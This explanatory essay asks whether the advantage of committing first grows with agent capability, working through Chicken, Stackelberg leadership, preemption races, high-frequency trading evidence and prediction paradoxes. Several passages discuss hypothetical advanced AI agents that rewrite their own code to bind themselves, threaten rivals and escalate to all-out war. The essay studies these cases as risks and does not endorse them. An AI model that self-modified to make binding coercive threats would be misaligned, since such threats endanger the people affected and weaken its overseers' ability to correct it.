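# Does the advantage of committing first grow or shrink as agents become more capable?

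## What does an agent gain by committing first?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what others choose. One of its older findings is that an agent (anything that picks actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a firm, a government or a computer program) can sometimes do better by giving up some of its options. It does this through commitment, a step that binds it to an action or rule even if it would later prefer to do something else. If the other side learns of the commitment in time to adjust, adjusting may be its best remaining option. Economists call the resulting benefit a first-mover advantage, and it occurs in wage talks, tariff negotiations and traffic.

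It is much less settled whether that advantage grows or shrinks as agents become more capable. A faster or smarter agent might commit sooner, but its rivals might also be smart enough to anticipate the commitment or stubborn enough to ignore it. Some writers on advanced AI are particularly interested in the question because a program could bind itself by editing its own code. Answering the question requires a measure of what the first mover gains and a baseline to compare it with.

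### Binding oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the idea its best-known form. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled that he thought of it in graduate school while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory (though not the book), and then saw it used during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. His standard example, from *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), is the sale of a house.

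Suppose a buyer values a house at $20,000, and the seller knows it. The buyer would like to pay $16,000, but saying so achieves little because the seller knows he would pay more rather than lose the house. Now suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the purchase would cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so he would walk away. The seller's best response (the action that gives an agent the best outcome given what the other agent does) is then to accept $16,000, if the seller prefers that to keeping the house.

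The bet makes the buyer's claim that he won't pay more both true and credible. But the commitment is fragile, because the seller can look for the third party and offer a small sum for releasing the buyer, threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000 and leave the third party with nothing. Bets with many people would hold better, because the seller would have to buy off all of them.

When the essay became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) added that the power to commit is equivalent to having the first move. He also warned against picturing a foot race that goes to the fastest. A runner who finishes first has won whatever the others do, but the outcome for an agent that commits first still depends on a second player whom it does not control. The commitment works only through that player's expectations. A threat also works through expectations, but Schelling distinguished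 the two because an ordinary commitment fixes what the agent will do regardless of the other player's choice, while a threat fixes how it will respond to that choice.

### Chicken, with numbers

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other on a narrow road. Each does best by going straight while the other swerves, and both do worst if neither swerves. The payoffs below are arbitrary except for their order, and every later calculation about Chicken uses them. The row driver's payoff comes first in each cell.

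| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Go straight** | 5, 1 | −5, −5 |

The usual example of commitment in this game is a driver who tears out the steering wheel and throws it out the window. Kokotajlo (2019) writes in *The Commitment Races problem* that the first driver to do so wins. Once one driver can only go straight, the other gets 1 for swerving or −5 for crashing, and therefore swerves. The driver who commits first gets 5 and the other gets 1.

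If neither driver can commit and both choose at once, the game has three Nash equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither player would gain by changing only its own. In two of them, one driver goes straight and the other swerves, but two identical drivers cannot tell from the game which of these equilibria they are in. In the third, both drivers choose at random with the same probabilities. Let *p* be the probability that the other driver goes straight. Swerving then has an expected payoff of 3(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 3 − 2*p*, and going straight has an expected payoff of 5(1 − *p*) − 5*p*, or 5 − 10*p*. A driver is willing to randomise only if the two are equal, which happens at *p* = 1/4. Each driver's expected payoff is then 2.5, and they crash one time in sixteen.

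First-mover value is what an agent gains by committing first, and these figures give two versions of it. Compared with choosing at the same time, in the symmetric equilibrium, a driver who commits first gains 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. Compared with committing second, the gain is 5 − 1 = 4. The second gain is larger by 1.5 because a driver does that much worse when the other commits first than when both choose at the same time. An agent deciding whether to commit at all should use the smaller figure, while one that expects somebody to commit and only needs to settle who should use the larger.

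When only one driver commits and the other follows, their payoffs add up to 6, compared with 5 in the symmetric equilibrium, because the commitment removes the risk of a crash. The driver who commits gets most of the 6.

### What a leader can count on

Economists use the term Stackelberg leadership for games in which one player commits and the other observes the commitment and then responds. The leader may commit to a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. The follower then sees the probabilities but not which action is selected.

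For this case there is a general guarantee. As von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, a leader able to commit to mixed strategies does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the same game played simultaneously. The core of the reasoning is simple. Take whichever Nash equilibrium the leader likes best. The leader can announce its own strategy from that equilibrium, and the follower's equilibrium reply is still a best response to it. If several replies tie, the leader can usually shift the odds by a hair so that the reply it wants becomes strictly the best. (In games where no such shift is available, the leader's payoff can fall anywhere in a range, and it is the top of the range that matches or beats every Nash payoff.)

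Committing first often leaves the leader strictly better off. Suppose the leader picks Up or Down and the follower picks Left or Right. With Up, the leader gets 1 against Left and 3 against Right; with Down, it gets 0 and 2. The follower gets 1 for playing Left against Up or Right against Down, and 0 otherwise. In simultaneous play, the leader picks Up, which gives it 1 more than Down whatever the follower does. The follower foresees this and picks Left, so the leader gets 1. If the leader instead commits to Down, the follower picks Right and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to choosing at random, with Down very slightly more likely than Up, the follower still picks Right and the leader averages almost 2.5.

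This kind of gain has no general upper limit. If the leader's payoffs of 3 and 2 were 1,001 and 1,000 instead, committing to Down would be worth 1,000, while simultaneous play would still be worth 1. The size of the advantage therefore depends heavily on the game. *On the value of commitment* (Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer, 2014) defines one measure for the benefit of committing to a single action, another for the benefit of committing to a mixed strategy, and a ratio for how much the second kind of commitment adds to the first. It derives how large these quantities can get in various classes of games and computes their averages over randomly drawn games.

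The leader gains from commitment in different ways in Chicken and the Up–Down game. According to *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (Leonardos and Melolidakis, 2018), whenever a leader's best commitment is a single action, that action and the follower's reply form a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, as long as the game has no awkward payoff ties. This is the case in Chicken, where commitment selects the equilibrium the leader prefers from those the simultaneous game already has. In the Up–Down game, commitment reaches an outcome that simultaneous play could not sustain.

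The follower does not always suffer, either. In Chicken it gets 1, the same as in its worst Nash equilibrium. For games with two actions a side, Leonardos and Melolidakis worked out when a follower gets less than it would in any Nash equilibrium. They also gave an example where the follower gains, the Traveler's Dilemma. Two travellers each claim a sum for identical lost luggage. The airline pays both the lower claim, and whoever made it also gets a small bonus taken from the other's payment. Because each can gain by undercutting the other, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to make the lowest permitted claim. When one traveller can commit, both get the same payoff, close to the best the pair could achieve.

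### Games in which it pays to go second

Committing first can hurt a player in rock-paper-scissors, because one who visibly commits to rock loses to paper every time. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, the leader gets −1, compared with an average of 0 in simultaneous play. The guarantee for leaders holds only because they can commit to probabilities. A leader who commits to playing each action a third of the time averages 0 whatever the follower does. An agent that can commit only to definite actions doesn't have this guarantee.

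When firms compete on price, committing first can help a firm but help its rival more. Suppose two firms have similar products and no production costs, and each sells 12 units, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price. If they set prices at the same time, each charges 4 and earns 32. If one commits first, its best price is about 4.29, and the other then charges about 4.07. These higher prices raise the leader's profit to 32.1 and the follower's to 33.2, so each firm would like the other to go first. Schelling had noticed this pattern in 1956, writing that price leadership may be an unprofitable distinction, which small firms evade and the large one has to accept.

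The result reverses when the firms commit to quantities. Suppose the market price is 12 minus total output, again with no costs. If the firms choose simultaneously, each produces 4 and earns 16. If one commits first, it produces 6 and earns 18, while the follower produces 3 and earns 9.

| Game | Leads | Same time | Follows | Value of leading against same time | Value of leading against following |
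|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 5 | 2.5 | 1 | +2.5 | +4 |
| Quantity competition | 18 | 16 | 9 | +2 | +9 |
| Price competition | 32.1 | 32 | 33.2 | +0.1 | −1.0 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, definite action | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, equal odds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Chicken and in quantity competition, an aggressive commitment makes the other side back down, and the leader benefits. In price competition, the follower's best response is to price slightly below the leader. The value of leading rather than moving simultaneously and the value of leading rather than following have opposite signs in the price row, so one has to specify which is meant. Von Stengel and Zamir's result compares leading with simultaneous play and does not establish whether leading beats following.

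### The commitment race

All of this takes the order of play as given. It is harder to determine who gets to lead, and Leonardos and Melolidakis thought nobody had conclusively settled that question. If the agents decide when to commit, and the game resembles Chicken, each has a reason to commit first.

In 1956, Schelling described the pure case of this advantage, an imagined culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Whoever makes the first firm offer wins. But if the parties bargain by letter, an offer binds its author on signing and reaches the other side only days later. Both parties can then sign before either letter arrives, each bound to terms the other cannot accept, and there is no sale.

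The game of Chicken shows how much agents can lose when their commitments cross, as the letters did. Suppose each driver decides, without seeing the other's decision, whether to commit to going straight or to wait. A driver who waits sees any commitment the other has made and swerves. If both wait, they play the ordinary simultaneous game, which is worth 2.5 to each. Let *q* be the chance that the other driver commits. The expected payoff is 5 − 10*q* from committing and 2.5 − 1.5*q* from waiting, so committing is better when *q* is below 5/17, or about 29%. In the symmetric equilibrium, each driver therefore commits about 29% of the time and expects about 2.06, which is less than the 2.5 each would expect if neither could commit.

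So a power that is worth 2.5 to an agent when only that agent has it can have negative value when both do. Something similar happens when the commitments are promises of payment. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) starts from an earlier finding about players who can promise each other payments, depending on the outcome, before they act. If the promises are simultaneous and unlimited in size, even a game that had an efficient equilibrium can end up in inefficient ones, because each player uses its promises to change the game in its own favour.

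In a commitment race, each agent wants to commit before the other does, and so commits earlier than would be best for both. Kokotajlo derives this from the premise that the agents are "consequentialists" in a narrow sense. They choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and give no weight to history, including whether somebody else's bad behaviour produced the options they face. Such an agent is both a bully and a coward, because it threatens anyone it expects to give in without retaliating, and gives in to a credible threat whenever resisting would be worse for it. When two such agents meet, whichever commits first can largely dictate what the other does.

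Each agent would also like to learn more before binding itself, and as a pair they would do better if both waited. But waiting risks being second, so they commit when they know less than they should. In Kokotajlo's example, two artificial agents think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies harshly. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution allows as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are respectable formulas for a fair split, but they can give different splits. Years later the agents meet, each sees the other as a bully, and they end up in all-out war.

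One objection is that agents clever enough to do this would also foresee the disaster. Kokotajlo replies that they have the incentive to commit before they become that clever, or at least clever in the relevant ways. Another objection is that brutal threats and ruinous fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo attributes this partly to reputation. Giving a bully your lunch money once encourages him to demand it again, so even a narrow consequentialist may refuse when the stakes are small. He doubts that this restraint would carry over to artificial agents, which might make more devastating threats, bind themselves more easily, and have less reason to fear retaliation.

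That reply is plausible, but it lists ways the restraint might fail without estimating how often it would, and Kokotajlo says he is not certain that the problem is a big one. The argument also depends heavily on the second agent being cowardly enough to give in to whatever commitment it finds already in place. If the second agent does not give in, going straight into it earns the first agent −5, and there is no advantage in committing first.

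### Clock order and logical order

In this argument, an agent commits first if the other agent's decision responds to its commitment, regardless of which acted earlier by the clock. As Kokotajlo describes it, agents learn about each other along their own separate timelines, and each accommodates the commitments it has learned of by the time it chooses.

Logical order is the order in which decisions depend on one another. An agent that predicts a choice and reacts to it decides after that choice in logical order, even if it decides earlier in time. Suppose that on Sunday one driver simulates the other, finds that the other will go straight on Monday no matter what, and arranges to swerve. The swerving driver settled its plans a day earlier but went second in logical order, and it gets a payoff of 1.

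In *Logical Time*, Abram Demski illustrates the idea with a chess player who imagines moving a bishop, sees that the resulting game would end in defeat, and decides not to move it. The imagined game never takes place, but the real one depends on it and so comes later in logical order. Similarly, an agent that tries to predict an event is trying to place itself after it. Two agents trying to predict each other are competing to be later, which Demski points out may be unwise, because in a game like Chicken it is better to be earlier. He offers the notion as an aid to intuition and doesn't define it formally. It is clear enough when the dependence runs in one direction, but becomes unclear when each agent's choice depends on a prediction of the other's.

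### What "more capable" covers

Schelling thought that intelligence, skill in debate, wealth and physical strength are not always advantages in bargaining, and are often disadvantages. A man who threatens to stab himself on your porch unless you give him $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. A sophisticated negotiator may have trouble seeming as obstinate as a truly obstinate one. If he is right, "capability" covers several things that could affect the value of committing first, and at least four of them need separate treatment.

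Speed of thought is how much reasoning an agent completes before a given moment. A faster thinker can commit earlier in clock time, but it could equally use the time it saves to think further.

An agent that is better at predicting others tends to move later in logical order, and whether this helps depends on the game. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that foresees its opponent's action and best-responds to it gets a payoff 1 higher than in simultaneous play. In Chicken, against an opponent set on going straight, its payoff is 1.5 lower than in simultaneous play.

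Readability is how much others can work out about an agent. The house buyer's bet is useless if the seller doesn't know about it. An agent whose intentions anyone can inspect may not need a bet, but it also can't bluff, and opponents can beat it at rock-paper-scissors unless it chooses its moves at random and keeps each choice hidden until it plays.

An agent must also be able to hold to its policy under pressure. In Chicken, a driver who has promised to go straight and sees the other car coming straight on would gain 6 by swerving at the last moment, getting 1 instead of −5. A driver who would swerve at that point was never committed, and a rival who can predict this will go straight and get 5.

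## Does faster thinking make agents commit earlier?

In this version of Chicken, a driver can commit by throwing out the steering wheel at any time before the cars meet. There is a reason to expect faster thinkers to commit earlier. The first driver to commit gets 5 and the second gets 1. A fast thinker works this out sooner and expects its rival to work it out too. If it expects the rival to commit at noon, it plans to commit at 11:59. The rival can foresee that plan and moves its own commitment to 11:58. Each step back gives the other driver a reason to take another, because going first instead of second gains 4 and committing a minute earlier gives up almost nothing.

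The main reason for an agent not to commit early is that it has learned less by then. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo expects this to hold agents back less than it should. He compares commitment races to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass, which lets a pot grow, or to take the larger share, which ends the game. Both would gain by letting the pot grow, but each wants to take the larger share one turn before the other does. Reasoning backward from the last turn, the first player therefore takes it on the first turn.

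As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. If she had been able to bind herself to the threat, she would have been stuck with a strategy she chose using a toddler's judgment.

In Chicken, moving a minute earlier gives an agent an advantage, and the agent need not be gullible to see this. That weakens the objection that an agent gullible enough to accept "commit now, before the others do" would accept other silly arguments for acting at once, and so would be too incompetent to do much harm. Kokotajlo hopes the objection is right but would not count on it.

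### How a race uses up its prize

Economists have studied the same shift toward earlier commitment among firms. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, modelled two firms that can each adopt a new technology at a cost that falls over time. The first adopter gains more than the second. A firm with no rival would wait for the best date, but a firm with a rival cannot, because the rival could adopt slightly earlier. Each firm keeps moving its date ahead of the other's until adopting first is worth no more than adopting second. One firm adopts at that date and ends up no better off than the other. Steg (2016), in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, describes this as competition reducing the value of the option to wait.

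The same idea can be applied to Chicken with a made-up formula. Suppose an agent that commits after *n* hours of thought gets 5 − 8/*n* if the other yields, because hasty commitments are worse, while the agent that yields always gets 1. An agent with no rival could think for 80 hours and get 4.9. If two agents see each other's commitments immediately, each will try to commit before the other, which moves the commitment earlier until 5 − 8/*n* equals 1, at two hours. One commits, the other yields, and each gets 1, compared with 2.5 if neither could commit.

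Now suppose both agents think ten times as fast. They do two hours' worth of thinking in 12 minutes, so they commit earlier by the clock, but they have thought just as much and get the same payoff. If their commitments instead improve through outside news, which arrives no faster than before, they still commit after two hours and the extra speed makes no difference. Equal speed-ups change the outcome only when something else, such as signal travel, does not speed up by the same factor.

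The result holds only if each firm can see the other's move and respond to it. Steg contrasts this with a 1981 model by Reinganum, in which firms fix their adoption dates in advance and keep to them even if the other adopts first. The result also depends on the number of firms. Fudenberg and Tirole found that with more than two, leading and following need not yield equal payoffs.

The gain from going first must also be large enough. If adopting together at a late date gives each agent at least as much as adopting first at any earlier date, waiting together is also an equilibrium. Waiting together is not an equilibrium in Chicken, because a well-prepared leader gets nearly 5, while a driver gets at most 3 when both hold back.

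### Commitments that cross

Fudenberg and Tirole's firms see each other's moves immediately. When news takes time to arrive, two commitments can cross, as Schelling's letters did. Let *q* be the probability that the rival commits without having seen the agent's own commitment. Committing then pays 5 − 10*q*, as before. If the agent expects the rival to commit anyway, its alternative is to wait, yield and get 1. Committing is better only if *q* is below 0.4. (The earlier threshold of 29% was lower because both drivers might wait, which was worth 2.5 to each.)

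Suppose news takes one second to travel, and a rival that has heard nothing is equally likely to commit at any moment, waiting 20 seconds on average. An agent that commits now collides with the rival if the rival committed in the last second or commits in the next one. The probability of a collision, *q*, is 1 − *e*^(−2/20), or about 10%, and the expected payoff from committing is about 4. If the rival thinks ten times faster and commits after two seconds on average, *q* rises to 63% and the expected payoff falls to about −1.3. If news also travels ten times faster, *q* falls back to 10%. Provided nobody changes behaviour in response, faster thinking therefore makes collisions more likely unless news speeds up at least as much, and faster detection makes them less likely.

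Fast trading systems already act in less time than a signal takes to travel between distant markets. Borrill (2026), in *Engineered Simultaneity*, puts their execution time below 10 microseconds, while light needs about 3,940 microseconds to travel between the New Jersey exchanges and the futures market near Chicago. Machines at the two ends could each act hundreds of times before either could learn of the other's first action. Borrill adds that two such events have no single order in physics.

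But a sensible rival would adjust to the risk of crossing. Suppose both drivers get a series of chances to commit, deciding simultaneously each time, with enough time between chances for each to learn what the other did. If only one commits, the other sees it and swerves, and if neither ever commits, they play the ordinary game. Working back from the last chance gives the symmetric equilibrium.

| Chances to commit | Expected payoff to each driver | Probability of a crash |
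|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 6% |
| 1 | 2.06 | 12% |
| 2 | 1.71 | 16% |
| 5 | 1.18 | 23% |
| 10 | 1.01 | 25% |

Faster detection gives the drivers more chances to commit before the cars meet, and in this version of the race they use them to race more. When many chances remain, each driver commits with a probability close to 0.4 at each one. This matches a general formula in Steg, which divides the gain from leading instead of following by the gain from leading instead of colliding, giving 4/10 in Chicken. Steg proved that as the intervals between chances shrink, both firms' payoffs fall to the follower's payoff wherever leading is worth more than following. The agents lose the prize through crashes in this version, and by committing too early in the version with hours of thought. They could avoid both losses if they had some way to settle who leads.

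### Evidence from fast trading

The best-measured races between fast decision-makers happen on financial exchanges, but they involve no commitment in the sense used here. A trader who loses misses a bargain but does not have to adapt to a binding choice by the winner, and when two orders arrive together, the exchange puts one ahead of the other. Evidence from these races can show whether competition makes agents act sooner and whether the prize shrinks as they do so, but not whether rivals yield to an agent that commits first.

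*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) studies gaps between the prices of two investments that track the same American share index. When one price moves first, a quick trader can profit before the other catches up. As traders got faster, they captured these gaps sooner. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, according to the Richmond Fed's *Research Spotlight*, but the profitability of these opportunities stayed constant.

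*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measures races between traders in London using nine weeks of exchange messages from 2015, including the failed attempts that ordinary trading data leave out. The typical winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived later but the exchange's systems processed it first. An average race was worth about £2, but there were 537 a day for each large company's shares, and the paper estimates the worldwide stakes at about $5 billion a year. Traders pay for their speed with microwave links, undersea cables and specialised hardware, so a constant prize per opportunity doesn't mean a constant profit after costs.

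*Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) treats similar races as the leading explanation for trades in Chicago that occur microseconds apart, but the public data omit the failed attempts that would confirm this explanation.

Cryptocurrency trading gives a different result on the prize. In *A Truckload of Satoshis*, Nemmi, La Morgia and colleagues (2026) looked for traders who convert one currency into another through a third because the detour is briefly cheaper. On Binance, the larger of the two exchanges they studied, the most common gap between the two trades in one major category fell from 70–80 milliseconds to under 10 milliseconds by 2023. The median return per conversion also fell. On Kraken, the other exchange, trades got faster too, but returns showed no clear trend. The researchers had to infer which trades belonged together and could not see failed attempts. Prices on Binance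 also became more consistent over the period, which may partly explain the lower returns.

Traders acted sooner in all of these markets where researchers could follow them over time. Whether the gross prize shrank depended on what created it. Neither trend carries over directly to Chicken, because the prize for committing first is a concession by the other side, whereas a price gap comes from outside the race.

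### Faster responses in the laboratory

Experiments with people suggest that faster responses can also make cooperation more likely. In *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2009), pairs played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When players could change their choice at any moment during a minute, the median rate of mutual cooperation reached 90% or more in most cases. With only eight rounds it was less than half as high, and in single-shot games it was close to zero. When a player can respond to a defection almost at once, the defector has little time to profit from it.

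Calford and Oprea (2017), in *Continuity, Inertia, and Strategic Uncertainty*, likewise found that behaviour in a timing game depends heavily on reaction lags. As the lag shrank, play gradually approached the pattern predicted for instant responses, although standard equilibrium theory implies that in some settings even a small lag should remove that pattern.

The calming effect in the prisoner's dilemma depends on the second player having a response that takes away the first mover's gain. In chicken, a driver facing a car with no steering wheel has no such response, since going straight would lower that driver's payoff by 6 compared with swerving.

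### The value of waiting

An agent that commits irrevocably cannot use anything it learns later. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the other driver cannot swerve because its steering has jammed, and an hour's thought would reveal this. The expected payoff from committing now is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5, or 4. An agent that waits can avoid the crash, but its rival may commit first. If a rival with working steering does so with probability *p*, the expected payoff from waiting is 4.6 − 3.6*p*, ignoring the risk of crossing. Waiting is therefore better if *p* is below one in six.

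Faster thinking can make waiting more attractive. If an agent needs six minutes to think instead of an hour, a rival of unchanged speed has less time to commit first, so *p*, the chance that it does, falls. If the rival speeds up equally, *p* stays the same. Good forecasters also gain more from waiting if they can use the extra time to choose better, but they lose that benefit when a rival is likely to commit before they finish.

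Tests on small AI models show that responding faster can lead to worse results. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in a simulated market that gave quicker responders better prices. The researchers made a model faster by using less precise arithmetic in some of its layers. Cutting its response time from 801 to 713 milliseconds raised its daily return from 23.1% to 26.5%, but a further cut to 623 milliseconds reduced the return to 12.9%, and at 558 milliseconds the return was zero. Smaller models responded even faster and lost money. The test used one day's data for two stocks, so the exact figures mean little, but the highest speed was clearly not the best. These models gained speed by giving up quality, which an agent would not have to do if it got its extra speed from better hardware.

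### Is there a deadline at all?

Knight Lee (2025) goes further in *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, arguing that capable agents have no reason to hurry. Lee considers superintelligent AIs that are too far apart to communicate and instead learn about each other by running simulations. Lee argues that such an AI only has to commit before it reads the other's commitment and before it has put so much computation into its decision that the other can no longer simulate it. Neither deadline is urgent, so the AI can take its time.

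Both sides would then commit without seeing the other's commitment, and their commitments could still clash. Lee's remedy is to limit the damage from small clashes. Suppose two agents each claim 51% of a pie. Each agent's rule destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half a point of the other's share for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51%. Each ends up with 47%. Without the second penalty, an agent could claim 70% in the hope that the other would give in, and lose nothing by it if the other stood firm.

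Lee soon became less confident, and in a note dated 13 April 2025 put the chance that the solution works at 75%, because an agent might accidentally imagine the other accurately enough to be swayed by its threats. Three days later, Lee reported a potentially fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its policy and yield to any opponent that had irrevocably bound itself to an ultimatum before learning of the exception. This would spare the agent a ruinous fight and would seem to create no new fights, because the exception excludes anyone who made the ultimatum in order to exploit it. But if agents adopt the exception, binding oneself to an ultimatum before learning of it becomes a winning strategy again, and the race may return. Lee still thought the pie rules might keep a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

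The original argument also assumes that nothing happens until somebody looks. This assumption fails in a game of chicken, because the drivers will meet at a particular time whether or not they have finished thinking, and one may see the other throw a steering wheel out of the window before making any commitment.

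## Does predicting the other side weaken its commitment or strengthen it?

One might expect a driver's commitment to lose its force when the other driver can predict it.

But the driver who foresaw on Sunday that the other would go straight on Monday could do no better than swerve, because choosing a best response to a prediction made it second in logical order. The other driver only had to be the sort who goes straight. It didn't have to show its commitment by throwing out the steering wheel, because the predictor had already worked out what it would do.

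### Chicken against an imperfect predictor

Real predictors make mistakes, so it matters how accurate they must be before this happens. Suppose one driver predicts the other's action correctly with probability *a*, whichever action the other takes. The predictor swerves if it expects the other to go straight, and goes straight if it expects the other to swerve. The other driver knows both *a* and this rule.

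If the other driver goes straight, the predictor swerves with probability *a* and otherwise the two collide, so the driver's expected payoff is 5*a* − 5(1 − *a*), or 10*a* − 5. If the driver swerves, it gets 1 when the predictor is right and 3 when the predictor is wrong and swerves too, so its expected payoff is *a* + 3(1 − *a*), or 3 − 2*a*. Going straight is better for the driver when *a* exceeds 2/3.

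The predictor averages 3 + 2*a* against a driver who swerves and 6*a* − 5 against one who goes straight.

| Accuracy | Other driver's payoff from going straight | Other driver's payoff from swerving | What the other driver does | Predictor's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 2 | Swerves | 4.0 |
| 60% | 1 | 1.8 | Swerves | 4.2 |
| Just under 2/3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | Swerves | 4.3 |
| Just over 2/3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | Goes straight | −1.0 |
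| 80% | 3 | 1.4 | Goes straight | −0.2 |
| 90% | 4 | 1.2 | Goes straight | 0.4 |
| 100% | 5 | 1 | Goes straight | 1.0 |

At two-thirds accuracy, a tiny improvement lowers the predictor's score by more than 5 points, and further improvement recovers only 2 of them. A perfect predictor gets 1 point, compared with the 2.5 it would expect if neither driver could predict.

Prediction contributes little to the high payoffs at the top of the table. At 50%, the predictor is effectively tossing a coin, but it still averages 4 because the other driver prefers to swerve when the odds of a collision are even. Better prediction adds only 0.3 to that average before it gives the other driver a reason to go straight.

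The threshold also depends on how bad a crash is. By going straight, the other driver gains 4 when the prediction is correct (5 instead of 1) and loses 8 when it is mistaken (−5 instead of 3), so going straight is worthwhile only if the predictor is right at least two-thirds of the time. If a crash were worth −50, the threshold would be 93%, and at −500 it would be 99.2%. An agent that relies on a predictor to yield in a dispute with catastrophic stakes is therefore trusting the predictor to be right almost every time.

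### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that the predictor always simulates the other driver and best-responds, rather than choosing a strategy of its own. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) points out that this assumption is common in writing about predictors. The other driver's calculation would change if the predictor sometimes refused to yield, or if each simulation reduced the predictor's payoff.

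A predictor willing to yield could do a little better than the table suggests. If it knows that opponents always go straight against a predictor as accurate as it is, it should treat any prediction of swerving as an error. It would then swerve every time and get 1 at any accuracy above 2/3. This would avoid the dip to −1, which comes from acting on faulty predictions, but the predictor's payoff would still fall from 4.3 to 1.

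For foresight to hurt the predictor, the other driver must also know about it. If the other driver doesn't know and goes straight a quarter of the time, as in the symmetric equilibrium, a perfect predictor gets 5 in three cases out of four and 1 in the fourth, for an average of 4. Secret foresight therefore raises the predictor's average payoff by 1.5, while foresight that the other driver knows about lowers it by 1.5.

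A further, more contentious assumption is that the other driver reasons as if its choice determines what the predictor foresaw, even though the prediction may already have been made. Philosophers disagree about this reasoning in Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if it foresaw that you would take only that box, and nothing if it foresaw that you would also take an open box containing $1,000. Some argue that you should take both boxes because the contents are already fixed, while others argue that you should take only the closed box because people who do so leave with the million.

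A driver who regards the prediction as fixed could end up in either of two positions in Chicken. If it expects to go straight, it expects the predictor to have foreseen this and to swerve, so going straight is best. If it expects to swerve, it expects the predictor to go straight, so swerving is best. Both expectations confirm themselves, and only a driver who treats its choice as settling the prediction has a clear reason to prefer the first. (A driver who can throw out the steering wheel before the predictor makes its forecast avoids the problem, since its action then causes the prediction in the ordinary way.)

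*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) considers a predictor that works by simulating your thoughts. You might be the simulated copy, in which case your choice would cause the prediction. If a simulated driver goes straight, the predictor swerves for the real one. But the paper adds that the copy will presumably stop existing soon after it decides. If you care only about your own fate, you should therefore decide as though you were the real person, because if you are the copy, your decision makes no difference to what happens to you.

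### The paradox of omniscience

In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* (1983), the political scientist Steven Brams used a theological example of perfect prediction, a game between a person and a superior being who knows in advance what the person will choose. In Chicken, the person goes straight and the being, knowing this, has to swerve. Brams called it a paradox that omniscience leaves its owner worse off, and he stressed that this happens only if the person knows the being is omniscient.

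Brams checked how widespread the problem is across the 78 distinct games in which two players have two actions each and rank the four outcomes without ties. Chicken and five others are fully vulnerable, meaning that the person gets their best outcome and the being gets less than its best. In two more games, the person can force the being into a lower-ranked outcome but gets only their own second-best. Both players would prefer a different outcome in those two games, but the being's omniscience prevents them from reaching it. *Superior Beings* (Brams 2007), the book that contains this chapter, counts 57 of the 78 as games of conflict, in which the players disagree about which outcome is best, so roughly one conflict game in ten is fully vulnerable.

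Being vulnerable in Brams's sense does not always mean that prediction hurts. Suppose two friends want to meet, and each prefers a different café. Each gets 3 for meeting at their own favourite, 2 for meeting at the other's and 0 for missing each other. This game fits Brams's conditions, because a friend who knows that the other can predict perfectly goes to their own favourite, and the predictor follows, getting 2 rather than the best possible 3. But if the friends choose independently in the symmetric equilibrium, they often miss each other and average 1.2 each. Prediction therefore helps both, though it helps the predicted friend more.

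Brams's remedy was to change the rules so that the players' first choices only set a starting position. Either player may then switch, the other may respond, and so on, until the player whose turn it is prefers to stay put. He later developed this into the "theory of moves". Suppose both drivers in Chicken start by swerving, for 3 each, and one considers switching to straight for 5. The other would then also switch to straight, bringing both down to −5. The first driver would go back to swerving, since 1 is better than −5, and the second would keep going straight and get 5. The first driver foresees that switching would take it from 3 to 1, so it keeps swerving.

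This could describe a strike or a tariff war, where both sides can endure the worst outcome for a while and then leave it, but not a collision between cars, or a driver who has no steering wheel and so no further moves to make. Allowing extra moves also tends to favour the stronger or quicker player, and Brams himself identified a second paradox, affecting six games, in which it may not help.

Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, disputes Brams's claim that the paradox can be resolved in normal games, where each player chooses once. Jordan concludes that omniscience is an asset in some games and a liability in others. That seems right for an agent that always best-responds. Brams's extra moves protect the omniscient player by letting it undo a concession, but a binding commitment by the other side is meant to prevent that.

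### Weakness as a commitment

A similar result holds for a player who has unlimited reasoning power but is not omniscient. Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, studied a repeated game between such a player and one restricted to strategies that a connected finite automaton can carry out. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of internal states. Each state prescribes an action, and the opponent's action determines which state comes next. "Connected" means that the machine can get from any state to any other, so an opponent's early experiments cannot put any state permanently out of reach.

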